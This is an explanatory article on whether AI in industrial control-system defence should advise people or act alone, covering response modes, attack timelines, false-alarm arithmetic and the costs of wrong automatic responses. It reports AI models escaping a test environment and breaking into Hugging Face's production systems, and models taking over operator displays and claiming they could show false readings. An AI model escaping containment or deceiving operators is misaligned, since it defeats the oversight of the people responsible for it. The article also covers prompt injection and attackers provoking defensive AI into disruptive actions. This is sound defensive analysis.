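# Advisory and autonomous AI in industrial cyber defence

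## What does it mean for AI to advise or to act in defending a plant?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as those in power stations, waterworks and factories. Intruders who reach it can stop production, damage equipment or injure people, so plant owners watch their control networks for signs of attack. Machine-learning algorithms have begun to appear in commercial OT security tools, and infrastructure operators view them with considerable caution, according to an article for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, by Kelsey Collington and colleagues from the University of Glasgow, the power company EDF and Britain's defence laboratory.

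When an AI that defends a plant's control system finds something suspicious, it can recommend a response and wait for a person to decide, or it can carry out the response itself. There are several arrangements in between, and the choice depends on how the plant works, what the action is and who would otherwise decide. AI that runs the industrial process, for example by tuning a furnace, is a different use with different risks.

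### How a plant's control system works

The control loop is the lowest level of a plant's control system. A sensor measures a temperature, pressure or flow and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, the set point, and sends a correction to an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor. The actuator changes the process, and the sensor measures again. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards agency. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. According to IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?*, a PLC reads inputs from sensors, runs a program that an engineer wrote and drives the outputs.

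The loops mostly run without people. Operators monitor readings and alarms on screens, where they can also change set points. Supervisory servers behind the screens collect data from many controllers and send commands back to them. A control centre for a pipeline or a water network might poll its distant sites every 5 or 60 seconds, to use NIST's examples. The next level up contains site-wide systems, such as the historian (a database of past readings), and above that is the ordinary business network.

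Engineers commonly sort all this into the numbered levels of the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, matches the levels with uses of AI.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
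| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory servers for one process or line | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems such as historians | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Threat detection across plant and office data, workflow optimisation |

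NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at level 1. Many designs also add a buffer network, known as a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the business and control sides. CISA places autonomous defence for both plant and office systems at levels 4 and 5. Software at those levels can analyse exported plant data without affecting the plant. To act on a controller, it needs a route through the barriers that keep attackers out, and an intruder who took over the software could use that route.

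The safety instrumented system is separate from this hierarchy. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, which it uses only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one. Engineers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure there could not disable it. NIST notes that some newer plants integrate the two, occasionally in a single device, which lets the safety system pass information to the control system. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) presents dividing networks more finely as a way to keep control and safety systems apart. As long as they are separate, the safety system remains a backstop if an attacker or a defensive AI disturbs the controls. If they share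 a network, an AI with authority over it may be able to disturb both.

### Detection and response

A detection system collects network traffic and logs, learns what normal behaviour looks like, and raises an alert when something departs from it. Control networks suit this method because their traffic is far more repetitive and predictable than office traffic. The events NIST lists as worth attention include repeated failed logins, unauthorised configuration changes, unfamiliar protocols, and remote logins for maintenance support that nobody requested. Any of these can be harmless. A false positive at this stage, meaning harmless activity flagged as an attack, takes up staff time and attention but does not affect the industrial process.

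Even detection can have side effects. Copying traffic from a network switch can slow the switch, and a monitoring program on an old controller or server uses memory and processing power that the machine may need for other tasks. NIST therefore recommends trying sensors in a test environment first.

A response action is anything that people or software do to stop or contain an attack, and it changes the plant itself. Routine office responses, such as restarting a suspect machine, suit plants poorly because many industrial processes run continuously and their owners schedule outages days or weeks ahead. NIST's guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It also advises plants to consider how automatic blocking could affect the process before they install an intrusion prevention system, which stops traffic as well as flagging it. The guide suggests placing such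 systems higher in the network, for instance at the edge of the DMZ.

Typical response actions, from the least to the most intrusive, are these:

1. Extra logging records more of what an account or device does. The process carries on as before, provided the device has room for the logs.
2. Stronger authentication makes a user prove their identity again, for example with a second factor. NIST wants access controls that do not get between operators and their machines, since a delay at the wrong moment is itself a hazard.
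3. Ending a remote session cuts off one outside user, along with whatever legitimate work that user was in the middle of.
4. Blocking write commands stops the messages that change set points or programs and lets through the ones that only read values. Operators can still see the process but cannot adjust it over the blocked path.
5. Isolating a host takes a computer off the network. If the host is an operator station, the control room loses that view of the plant, and a loss of communication can trigger a fail-safe shutdown.
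6. Resetting a controller restarts or reloads the PLC, and its control loops stop in the meantime.

The order is a rule of thumb. Isolating a spare engineering laptop disrupts less than blocking writes to a controller whose set point the operators adjust all day. But a mistaken response towards the end of the list can halt production or endanger people, so who decides matters more in a plant than in an office.

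### One vendor login, from advice to autonomy

In a hypothetical case, an account belonging to the manufacturer of a waterworks' chemical dosing equipment logs in through the remote-access server at two in the morning and connects to the workstation that engineers use to program the dosing PLC. The monitoring AI flags the login, for which no work order exists. Someone may have stolen the password, or the night shift may have phoned the manufacturer about a failing pump and not yet recorded the call.

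In advisory mode, the AI shows the evidence and recommends ending the session. A person weighs this and, if convinced, ends the session with the usual tools. In approval mode, the AI prepares the command and executes it once a person approves, which saves the time spent finding the right console and typing the command. These two modes are called consultative because no response action happens without a human decision.

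In veto mode, the AI announces that it will end the session in, say, two minutes unless someone stops it. If nobody reads the message, the session closes, whereas in approval mode it would stay open. This matters in practice for OT because many components are in remote places without permanent staff, as NIST points out in its advice on response.

Under bounded autonomy, the AI acts without asking for approval, but only on listed assets, with listed actions and under listed conditions. The waterworks might allow it to end vendor sessions on the remote-access server if they have no work order and nobody is loading a program into a controller at the time. If these conditions hold, the AI ends the session at once and sends the control room a notice, along with a rehearsed procedure for restoring access (a rollback). If a program transfer is under way, the AI can only recommend an action.

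A fully autonomous AI has no such list, so it could end the session, classify the dosing program as altered and reload the PLC from a backup before anyone had read the first alert.

Other schemes divide the range differently. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and ties each level to a role for the human and the amount of trust the task requires.

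In this literature, a person "in the loop" has to decide before anything happens, as in advisory and approval mode. A person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, but the system acts by itself. Veto mode lets that person step in before the system acts, while under bounded autonomy the chance usually comes afterwards, as a rollback. Usage is loose, however. Collington and colleagues, in the BCS article, speak of an operator "in the loop" in both situations. They advise organisations to spell out whether the operator makes the final decision or supervises the machine's decisions and can intervene, which is much harder to misread than either phrase.

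One product can also run in several modes at once. Collington and colleagues argue that a level of automation belongs to a specific task rather than a whole system, and they recommend breaking systems and processes down as far as is practical and judging each part separately. The waterworks could let the AI add logging anywhere on its own, end vendor sessions in veto mode, and only advise on anything that touches the dosing PLC. The mode may also depend on the state of the plant. The BCS article contrasts a nuclear station that is generating electricity with one in a planned outage, when upgrades raise the risk of introducing a cyber incident. A login by an unfamiliar contractor is ordinary during an outage but unusual during steady generation. Designers can write the modes into the software as formal states, with rules for entering and leaving each.

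### Which part of the work the machine does

A label such as "advisory" covers several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The model is meant as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

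At the waterworks, gathering means collecting the login record, the work orders and the traffic to the programming workstation. Analysis means comparing them with the vendor's past behaviour and judging the login abnormal. Choosing means picking "end the session" over "add logging" or "do nothing", and carrying out means sending the command. In advisory mode, the first two stages may be almost fully automatic, while the last is entirely manual. Approval mode differs from advisory mode only in the last stage. Veto mode and bounded autonomy shift the choice itself towards the machine.

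Researchers often describe the degree of automation with a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At four consecutive steps near the middle, from lower to higher automation, the computer suggests an action, executes it if the human approves, executes it unless the human stops it in time, or executes it and reports afterwards. These steps correspond closely to advisory mode, approval mode, veto mode and autonomous action. The scale does not list the assets, actions and conditions that set the bounds in bounded autonomy, so a plant has to supply them from its own engineering knowledge.

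Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. In a consultative mode, a person decides based on the software's account of the situation. The AI at the waterworks has no record of the phone call about the pump, so its summary shows a login but no reason for it. An analyst who sees only the summary has little basis for rejecting the recommendation, even though the decision is formally theirs.

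### Who decides in practice

Security analysts often see the alert first. They work in a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's networks and responds to attacks, sometimes for offices and plants together. These teams routinely receive more alerts than they can review. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which such teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Analysts are already used to automatic response, since their software can block network addresses, isolate computers and revoke accounts by following prepared playbooks. An analyst is therefore likely to see little harm in ending the vendor's session and to think it reckless to leave it open.

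The control-room operator is responsible for the process. According to the BCS article, security roles are fairly new in OT, and employers often add them to an existing job, where they can distract someone whose main concern is safe operation. An operator who has just asked the manufacturer to look at the pump wants the manufacturer's session open.

Control engineers, rather than IT staff, typically manage control networks. They know what the dosing program does and whether the line will keep running if the connection drops halfway through a change. They also depend on the vendor. NIST notes that service for OT equipment sometimes comes from a single supplier, and that a support contract may promise help within 15 minutes at any hour. To meet that promise, the supplier needs access to the equipment.

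NIST recommends a response plan that names an incident commander, operations leaders, safety personnel, on-call staff for both OT and IT, and outside technical support. Few of these people will be at work at two in the morning. A plant that chooses approval mode must therefore decide whose approval counts and how that person will learn what the others know. The analyst can answer within a minute but has not heard about the pump, while the operator knows about the pump but may never have been trained to recognise an intrusion.

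## Do attacks leave time for a human decision?

The analyst and the control-room operator at the waterworks each know something the other needs, and finding that out takes time. The usual argument for letting an AI act alone is that attackers will not leave them that time. Booker and Musman (2020) argue in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* that cyberattacks can run at machine speed, far too fast for a person in the loop and sometimes too fast for a person on the loop.

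Security companies have since published figures for office networks on breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the ability to move into other systems. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy and defence contractor, put the 2025 average at under 30 minutes and the fastest cases at seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026). *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) cites a figure of 34 minutes from the security company ReliaQuest, with a fastest case of four minutes. These figures exclude the time an intruder then needs to cross from the office network into the plant.

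### Sixteen minutes in a laboratory plant

Booz Allen tested the crossing in a laboratory and published preliminary results on 6 October 2026. Its mock factory, in an isolated facility in Chantilly, Virginia, had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The network had layered zones like those of a working plant. The testers gave two AI models the boundaries of the subnetworks and general instructions, but no source code or engineering documents. Both models came from leading developers that Booz Allen declined to name, according to Infocom, a Greek technology news site.

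Frontier AI models met all eight attack objectives set by Booz Allen. One run took just over 16 minutes from the first breach of the perimeter to the first action in the control zone, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports. In another test, the models found a robotic arm and moved it within minutes. A skilled engineer could have used most of the same methods, but the models were faster, combining in a single run work that used to take several specialists days.

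A person had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. The tests therefore did not show an AI attacking a plant without human involvement, although the models may have lost time waiting for approvals that a real attacker would not need. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, and that only independent replication could establish how broadly the results apply. The sixteen-minute time comes from a single run, so it may not be typical. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in concluding that people are too slow, since its Vellox product line includes software for autonomous response.

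### How long people take

A human response has five stages. The monitoring system raises an alert, and an analyst works out whether it is real (triage). The analyst calls the control room to ask what the plant is doing. Someone with authority approves an action, and someone carries it out.

Medairy and Turner, both Booz Allen executives, report a measurement from research for one of the company's products. A traditional security operations centre took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while the automated attacker took six minutes to gain full control of the network's domain. The 45 minutes cover triage and approval together, but not carrying out the approved action. The measurement comes from an IT network, which has no control room to call, so a plant would need extra time for that call.

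The table below compares a possible response with the 16-minute run, timed from when the intruder breaches the perimeter. Every duration in the table is an assumption, and a fairly optimistic one, since an analyst is at the desk, the operator answers the phone and the approver is awake. Veto mode has the two-minute delay from the waterworks example.

| Stage (assumed minutes) | Advisory mode | Approval mode | Veto mode | Bounded autonomy |
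|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to alert | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Triage | 5 | 5 | none | none |
| Call to the control room | 5 | 5 | none | none |
| Approval or veto delay | 3 | 3 | 2 | none |
| Execution | 4 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Response complete | minute 19 | about minute 15 | about minute 4 | about minute 2 |

On these assumptions, advisory mode finishes three minutes after the intruder has begun acting in the control zone, and approval mode finishes about a minute before, which is too small a margin to rely on. If the measured 45 minutes replace the assumed triage, call and approval, the approval comes at minute 47, half an hour late. Approval mode cannot prevent this delay because it shortens only the last stage, and most of the delay comes from people working out what is happening and reaching one another.

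The result depends even more on the first row. If the alert came at minute 12, both consultative modes would fail, but the other two would still finish in time. If no alert came, none of the four modes would help. That could happen, because Booz Allen's models became harder to detect once they used the plant's own protocols and trusted connections.

An intruder who is already acting in the control zone may still need much longer to do serious harm, and a separate safety system may stop the process first, so a response at minute 19 can be worth having. However, calling the control room may help less than it seems. In one test the models took over the operators' display, and according to one model's output, that model could also make the screens show false information. Nobody tested whether false readings would deceive a real operator, as Eurasia Review observes. But an operator who checks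 the process on a compromised screen could mistakenly tell the analyst that it is running normally.

Medairy and Turner would save time by moving the human decision to before the attack. Under their three-tier scheme, software quarantines suspicious files automatically, revokes credentials once one person confirms, and leaves high-risk decisions to people, who follow a script with defined triggers. The scheme is meant for organisations in general, and its tiers need redrawing for a plant. An earlier Booz Allen report, summarised in ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*, lists isolating compromised systems among the actions to automate within set thresholds. In a plant, that could mean isolating an operator station.

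### Would the person decide better than the machine?

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, disputes the assumption made so far that a human decision is worth waiting for. The chapter describes software that runs on the system it defends and responds to attacks there, usually without human approval. The idea came out of a NATO research project.

Kott argues that a person is even less likely to correct a cyber-defence agent successfully than to take over successfully from a self-driving car. In Kott's example, a pedestrian appears in the road, and the passenger can either grab the wheel or let the car carry out its collision-avoidance routine. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert and less capable than the system, so it is better not to interfere. Humans are at a greater disadvantage in cyber defence than in driving. Cars were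 designed for human drivers, and many people drive well, but hardly anything in cyber defence was designed for people, and there is too much information and events are too brief for them to take in.

Booker and Musman modelled a deliberately tiny network of four computers, two of which are targets. At each step the defender can reset one intermediate machine, reset everything or do nothing. The sensors sometimes give wrong readings, every reset carries a penalty, and losing a target carries a much larger one. The best strategy can still be very complicated. Some solutions, written out as a graph of what to do after each sequence of readings, have more than 100,000 nodes. Booker and Musman doubt that a person forced to decide in a hurry could manage the subtleties of such a strategy, and they note that hurried human responses can be worse than the attack.

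The car analogy fits some plants better than others. Kott has in mind a vehicle or an industrial robot with no security expert aboard, whose link to a remote centre the malware has cut or faked. That is much closer to an unstaffed pumping station than to a staffed control room. The passenger sees the same pedestrian as the car's sensors, whereas the operator at the waterworks knows about a phone call that appears in none of the AI's data. A car about to hit someone also has to act at once, while many suspicious logins leave time to ask a question. The analogy is an argument from plausibility and doesn't measure how often people step in successfully.

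Kott's position is also less absolute than the analogy suggests. He accepts that an agent might disable important software or corrupt data, and that no design can rule this out. He expects remote human centres to work alongside agents, with a clear procedure for passing responsibility between them. People would still choose the agent's goals, training data and tests, and could change its constraints while it runs, so long as they do so deliberately and not during an attack. He is therefore arguing against asking for approval during an attack, which is compatible with bounded autonomy, where people set the limits beforehand.

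### The months before the sixteen minutes

The 16-minute measurement starts at the perimeter of a laboratory network, whereas real attacks on plants have usually started elsewhere and much earlier. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), which the firewall maker wrote with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, combines 20 years of incident records with data from more than 61,000 firewalls in OT environments. According to the company's summary, *Why OT Defenses Often Start Too Late*, attackers were present for an average of about 185 days (the dwell time) before they began the disruptive part of the attack. About 70% of the attacks that affected industrial operations began in IT systems, and 82.8% of the recorded attacker activity belonged to the preparatory phase.

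A 45-minute approval is no obstacle if an analyst has half a year. For much of that time, the intruder is also still on office machines, where a response is less likely to disturb the industrial process. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an earlier paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommended that teams of specialists hunt for intruders during the long reconnaissance that attacks on industrial networks require.

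The average comes from a historical analysis of only 27 publicly disclosed incidents from 2000 to 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*. It therefore predates capable AI attackers, and a few very long campaigns could have raised it. A long dwell time gives defenders warning only if they detect the attacker. Each incident left an average of 430 traces in the preparatory phase, of which the researchers classed 205 as highly perceivable, yet the attackers still reached the disruptive stage. The defenders had time but mostly lacked detection, which an AI can improve in advisory mode without any authority to act.

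Software can also speed up the investigation that follows. Researchers at PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, tested an AI system called ALOHA on a simulated water-treatment plant. Defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours with ALOHA, whereas with most systems it would have taken weeks just to reconstruct the attack.

AI may also shorten attackers' preparation. Xu Zou, an executive at Palo Alto Networks, told Help Net Security that even an attacker with AI must pass several layers of control and cross the boundary between IT and OT, and that each crossing produces signals. Zou recommends triggering automated containment or pre-approved responses as soon as those signals appear. His company argues that defenders have plenty of time, but it also wants some responses to be automatic at the boundary, where its firewalls sit, rather than among the controllers.

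### What slows an AI attacker down

A live plant may be easier or harder to attack than Booz Allen's mock factory, depending on its architecture, equipment, engineered safeguards and the access the attacker starts with. In the tests, firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual machines slowed the models, blocked some actions and flagged some unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start, but the models often found ways around these barriers.

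A second set of experiments shows that attacks on a hardened network can take much longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with separate corporate, management and research zones and no deliberately planted route through them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, but the median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A 45-minute approval would take up about 5% of that time, provided the alert came early.

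This was an enterprise network with no industrial equipment, so the two times are not directly comparable. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no human or AI responders. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But the margin is shrinking quickly. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours on the same network, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

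AISI also has an industrial test, a simulated attack called Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed the test because it got stuck in the IT sections. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In both cases the network was undefended and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. An attacker who has to avoid detection would probably be slower.

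AI can still need expert help to develop exploits for particular controllers. When the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one PLC model to another, the work required significant human guidance and accidentally destroyed hardware, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026).

Segmentation therefore gives defenders more time without giving any software authority to act, though in Booz Allen's tests it delayed attacks rather than preventing them. It also helps plants that cannot patch quickly. In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy recommends segmentation, firewalls and minimal access rights to partly compensate for equipment that no longer receives updates.

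### Fast and slow in recent attacks

In October 2022 the Russian military unit known as Sandworm attacked Ukraine's power grid during a mass missile strike. It had spent months learning how the substations' control systems worked, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and then used them to trip circuit breakers. Opening a breaker takes a fraction of a second, so asking a person to approve a response by then would have been pointless. An alert three months earlier could have waited until the next day for a human decision.

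Recovery is often slow as well. In the roughly six months before Booz Allen's results appeared, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. According to SANS, a security training organisation, hackers in Norway took remote control of a dam and opened its floodgates. Simonovich describes the problem as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". A long recovery makes every minute saved at the start more valuable, but a mistaken response can also take a plant offline, so slow recovery does not settle who should decide.

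At least one attack by autonomous AI has already happened outside a laboratory, though not in a plant. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which develops open-source AI models and tools. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before it compromised customer data, according to MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says*. The director of FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services, concluded that suppliers must be able to respond at machine speed. The episode also shows that defenders can contain an autonomous attacker before it does the worst damage.

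In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos described the closest known case to an AI-assisted attack on a plant. An intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route towards OT. It invented no new exploit, but it reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. At that stage a defender could still have closed the route on the IT side, before any controller was involved.

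## What can a wrong automatic response cost, and when is it better to ask first?

Closing a suspicious route that turns out to carry harmless traffic usually means, on an office network, that someone loses access for a while and calls the help desk, but the same mistake among the controllers can stop the plant. An AI that acts without asking will sometimes make this mistake, so the minutes it saves during a real attack have to outweigh the damage it does when there is no attack.

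### How a defensive action does harm

Isolating an operator station causes loss of view. At the waterworks, the dosing pumps keep running, but operators may not notice a rising chlorine level unless a second station or a gauge on the pipe shows it. Without either, they have to choose between running the plant without seeing the chlorine level and shutting it down.

Blocking write commands causes loss of control instead, so someone has to go to the pump and adjust it by hand. At an unstaffed site, that may mean an hour's drive.

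Cutting a connection can trigger a fail-safe shutdown, which protects people and equipment but causes needless disruption if nothing was wrong. A continuous process can take much longer to restart than to stop, and customers of a waterworks or power station may have no water or electricity in the meantime.

Automatic responses are especially likely to disrupt repair work by mistake, because it looks so much like an attack. An engineer restoring a failed PLC may log in at three in the morning, stop the controller and load a new program within a few minutes. This sequence is rare in the normal plant traffic from which the AI has learned. If the AI blocks the transfer, the controller stays down. If it also disables the engineer's account, it locks out the person best able to fix the problem, possibly during a real attack, when recovery is most urgent.

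Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe a similar mistake in corporate IT. An autonomous agent sees a mass renaming of files on an important server, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes the application's account. The renaming was an approved bulk migration, and the quarantine interrupts a service that customers use. The agent's operating limits did not cover the migration window because the organisation had not updated them to match its change schedule. In a second scenario, an agent locks out many users, and the remedy is to withdraw its authority to revoke credentials across the organisation. Both scenarios are thought experiments, so they illustrate how such errors could arise but not how often they do.

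Some specialists would keep automatic blocking away from the industrial process. O'Reilly's textbook *Industrial Cybersecurity* recommends leaving intrusion prevention out of the industrial zone because false positives could disrupt control traffic. The IEC 62443 standards for industrial security require that security measures leave a plant's essential functions intact. CISA warns that AI alarm errors could cause needless downtime or safety incidents, and it recommends limiting AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop. That recommendation covers all AI in OT, including AI that runs the process, and is not specific to defensive software.

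### Hatch and CrowdStrike

Two real outages show how software that was supposed to help can stop operations. Neither involved an AI defender.

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia went into an emergency shutdown that lasted 48 hours. Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post* that an engineer had installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on both. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the nuclear fuel and shut the unit down. Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, said that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the malfunction had never endangered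 the plant.

The company's technicians knew that some business computers had a two-way connection to the control network, but, according to Krebs, the engineer who installed the update did not.

Restarting a suspect computer is also a routine security response. An AI with authority to restart machines on the business network, and no record of that connection, could have caused the same shutdown. Its limits would have looked cautious because they excluded every controller. The safety of a list of permitted assets depends on how well staff know what relies on those assets. Some people at Hatch knew this, but the person working on the computer did not.

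The outage of 19 July 2024 began with an update to Falcon, a security program sold by the US company CrowdStrike. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules over the internet without changing the program's code, so that customers quickly get protection against new attack techniques. The rules in this update required Falcon to check 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of the list in memory and the computer crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

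The mismatch dated from February. Tests missed it because the test rules accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so the program never had to read that field. The first rules sent to customers also accepted any value there. The software that validates new rules was also written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and has since done so. It has also given customers more control over when and where the updates arrive.

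Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the total. Some were in factories. *Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage* (Jin and Sriram, 2024) reported that Tesla stopped lines in Texas and Nevada, and that an internal email listed manufacturing devices among the machines showing blue error screens. DirectIndustry (2024) reported significant disruption at Siemens, including its factories, and production delays at BMW and Mercedes-Benz, though BMW's plants soon resumed work. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

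The faulty rules were what CrowdStrike calls behavioural heuristics, which are separate from the AI detection in the same product, so no AI had mistaken harmless activity for an attack. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge this, and cite the outage only as evidence that security tools can take down the services they protect. The outage is relevant to autonomous defence mainly because of its scale. An analyst who wrongly isolates a computer affects only that computer, but a software fault can recur wherever the software is installed. CrowdStrike designed these updates to keep pace with changing threats, which is also the usual reason for letting an AI act alone.

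### How an attacker could provoke the response

If the AI isolates a machine whenever it detects a certain pattern of activity, an intruder who can imitate the pattern can get the machine isolated. The intruder can do this without understanding the industrial process or gaining control of a PLC, because the defensive AI already has the authority to disrupt the plant.

A 2020 CSET paper described research in which small, abnormal disturbances in a control system's data set off many false alarms in a machine-learning detector without altering the process. The worry at the time was that people would start ignoring the alarms or make the detector less sensitive. If the detector can also act, each false alarm may trigger a response.

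CSET explains that attackers can learn how a detector behaves by feeding it inputs and recording the results. An advisory system gives an outsider little to record, because its output goes to a screen in the control room. An autonomous system ends sessions and cuts connections, so an intruder can see which behaviour triggered the response.

The intruder can also choose when to trigger the automatic response. Cutting off the dosing vendor is usually a nuisance, but it is serious when the vendor is repairing the only working pump. An intruder who plans to tamper with the process might first trigger the defensive AI to isolate the operator stations, causing the loss of view that the attack needs.

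Conventional protection has a similar weakness. CSET points out that false pressure readings could trigger a pipeline's safety mechanism, and malware has shut down plants by accident. In 2014 someone reportedly discovered a copy of Havex, malware that can gather information about industrial networks, after it had set off an emergency shutdown. In 2017 a programming error in malware at a Saudi oil and gas plant put the safety system into its fail-safe state, which stopped the plant. Without that error, the attackers would have had access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage. The shutdown was less harmful than such damage would have been, so a stop caused by an intruder is not always a loss for the defender.

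Asking a person first makes it harder for an attacker to provoke a wrong response. An operator who knows that the vendor is repairing a pump can refuse to end the vendor's session. But the attacker can then try to overwhelm the operator with alarms. According to CSET, many simultaneous alarms contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island by obscuring the state of the plant.

CISA adds that attackers can manipulate an AI's data, model or software directly, for instance through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a language model reads. CISA encourages plants to push data out of the control network to the AI rather than give the AI standing access to that network. A manipulated AI could then give bad advice but not send a command. A plant that wants an AI to respond autonomously among the controllers has to give up some of this protection.

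### Why most alerts are false

Even without an attacker's interference, nearly all of a very accurate detector's alerts can be false. Attacks are a tiny fraction of the events it examines, so a small error rate on harmless events produces far more false alerts than real ones. This is called the base-rate problem.

Suppose the AI at the waterworks examines 10,000 events, such as logins, connections and commands, each day, and 1 event in 100,000 is hostile. Suppose also that it detects 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

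Over 100 days, the AI examines a million events. Ten are hostile, and it flags 9.9 of them on average. The other 999,990 are harmless, and it flags about 1,000 of those. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

If the AI isolated a machine after every alert, it would do so wrongly ten times a day and correctly about once every ten days. A supplier could still truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate, because it classifies that share of all events correctly.

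Better detection would hardly help. If the AI caught every hostile event, the share of real alerts would still be about 1%. Fewer false alarms make a much larger difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 50% |

A plant can also move up the table without its operators noticing. CISA warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, so an AI that was accurate enough last year to be trusted to act on its own may raise many more false alarms after new pumps are installed.

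Additional evidence can make an alert more credible. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there is one real alert for every 101 false ones. Suppose the AI finds a second sign that is 25 times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity. The odds of an attack become 25 to 101, a probability of about 20%. This calculation works only if the two signs are independent. An unusual login time and a missing work order are not independent if one hurried phone call about a failing pump explains both. Clusters of alerts need the same care, because an attack and a night of maintenance can both produce many unusual events in quick succession.

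### A rule for acting or asking

The chance that an alert is real does not settle the matter alone. A 20% chance of an attack is ample reason to record more data and a poor reason to stop a turbine. A plant can compare the two choices by their expected cost, meaning the average cost over many alerts of the same kind. The comparison needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the alert is real.
- F is the cost of a wrong response.
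- r is the share of false alarms that a human reviewer catches.
- W is the cost of the delay while the reviewer considers a real alert.
- m is the chance that the reviewer rejects a real alert.
- L is the loss if a real attack goes unanswered.

Assume that an immediate response prevents all the damage from a real attack. An AI that acts alone then costs the plant something only when the alert is false, so its expected cost is

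(1 − p)F.

If the AI asks first, a false alarm still costs F when the reviewer fails to catch it, which happens with probability 1 − r. A real alert costs W if the reviewer approves the response and L if the reviewer rejects it. The expected cost of asking is

(1 − p)(1 − r)F + p[(1 − m)W + mL].

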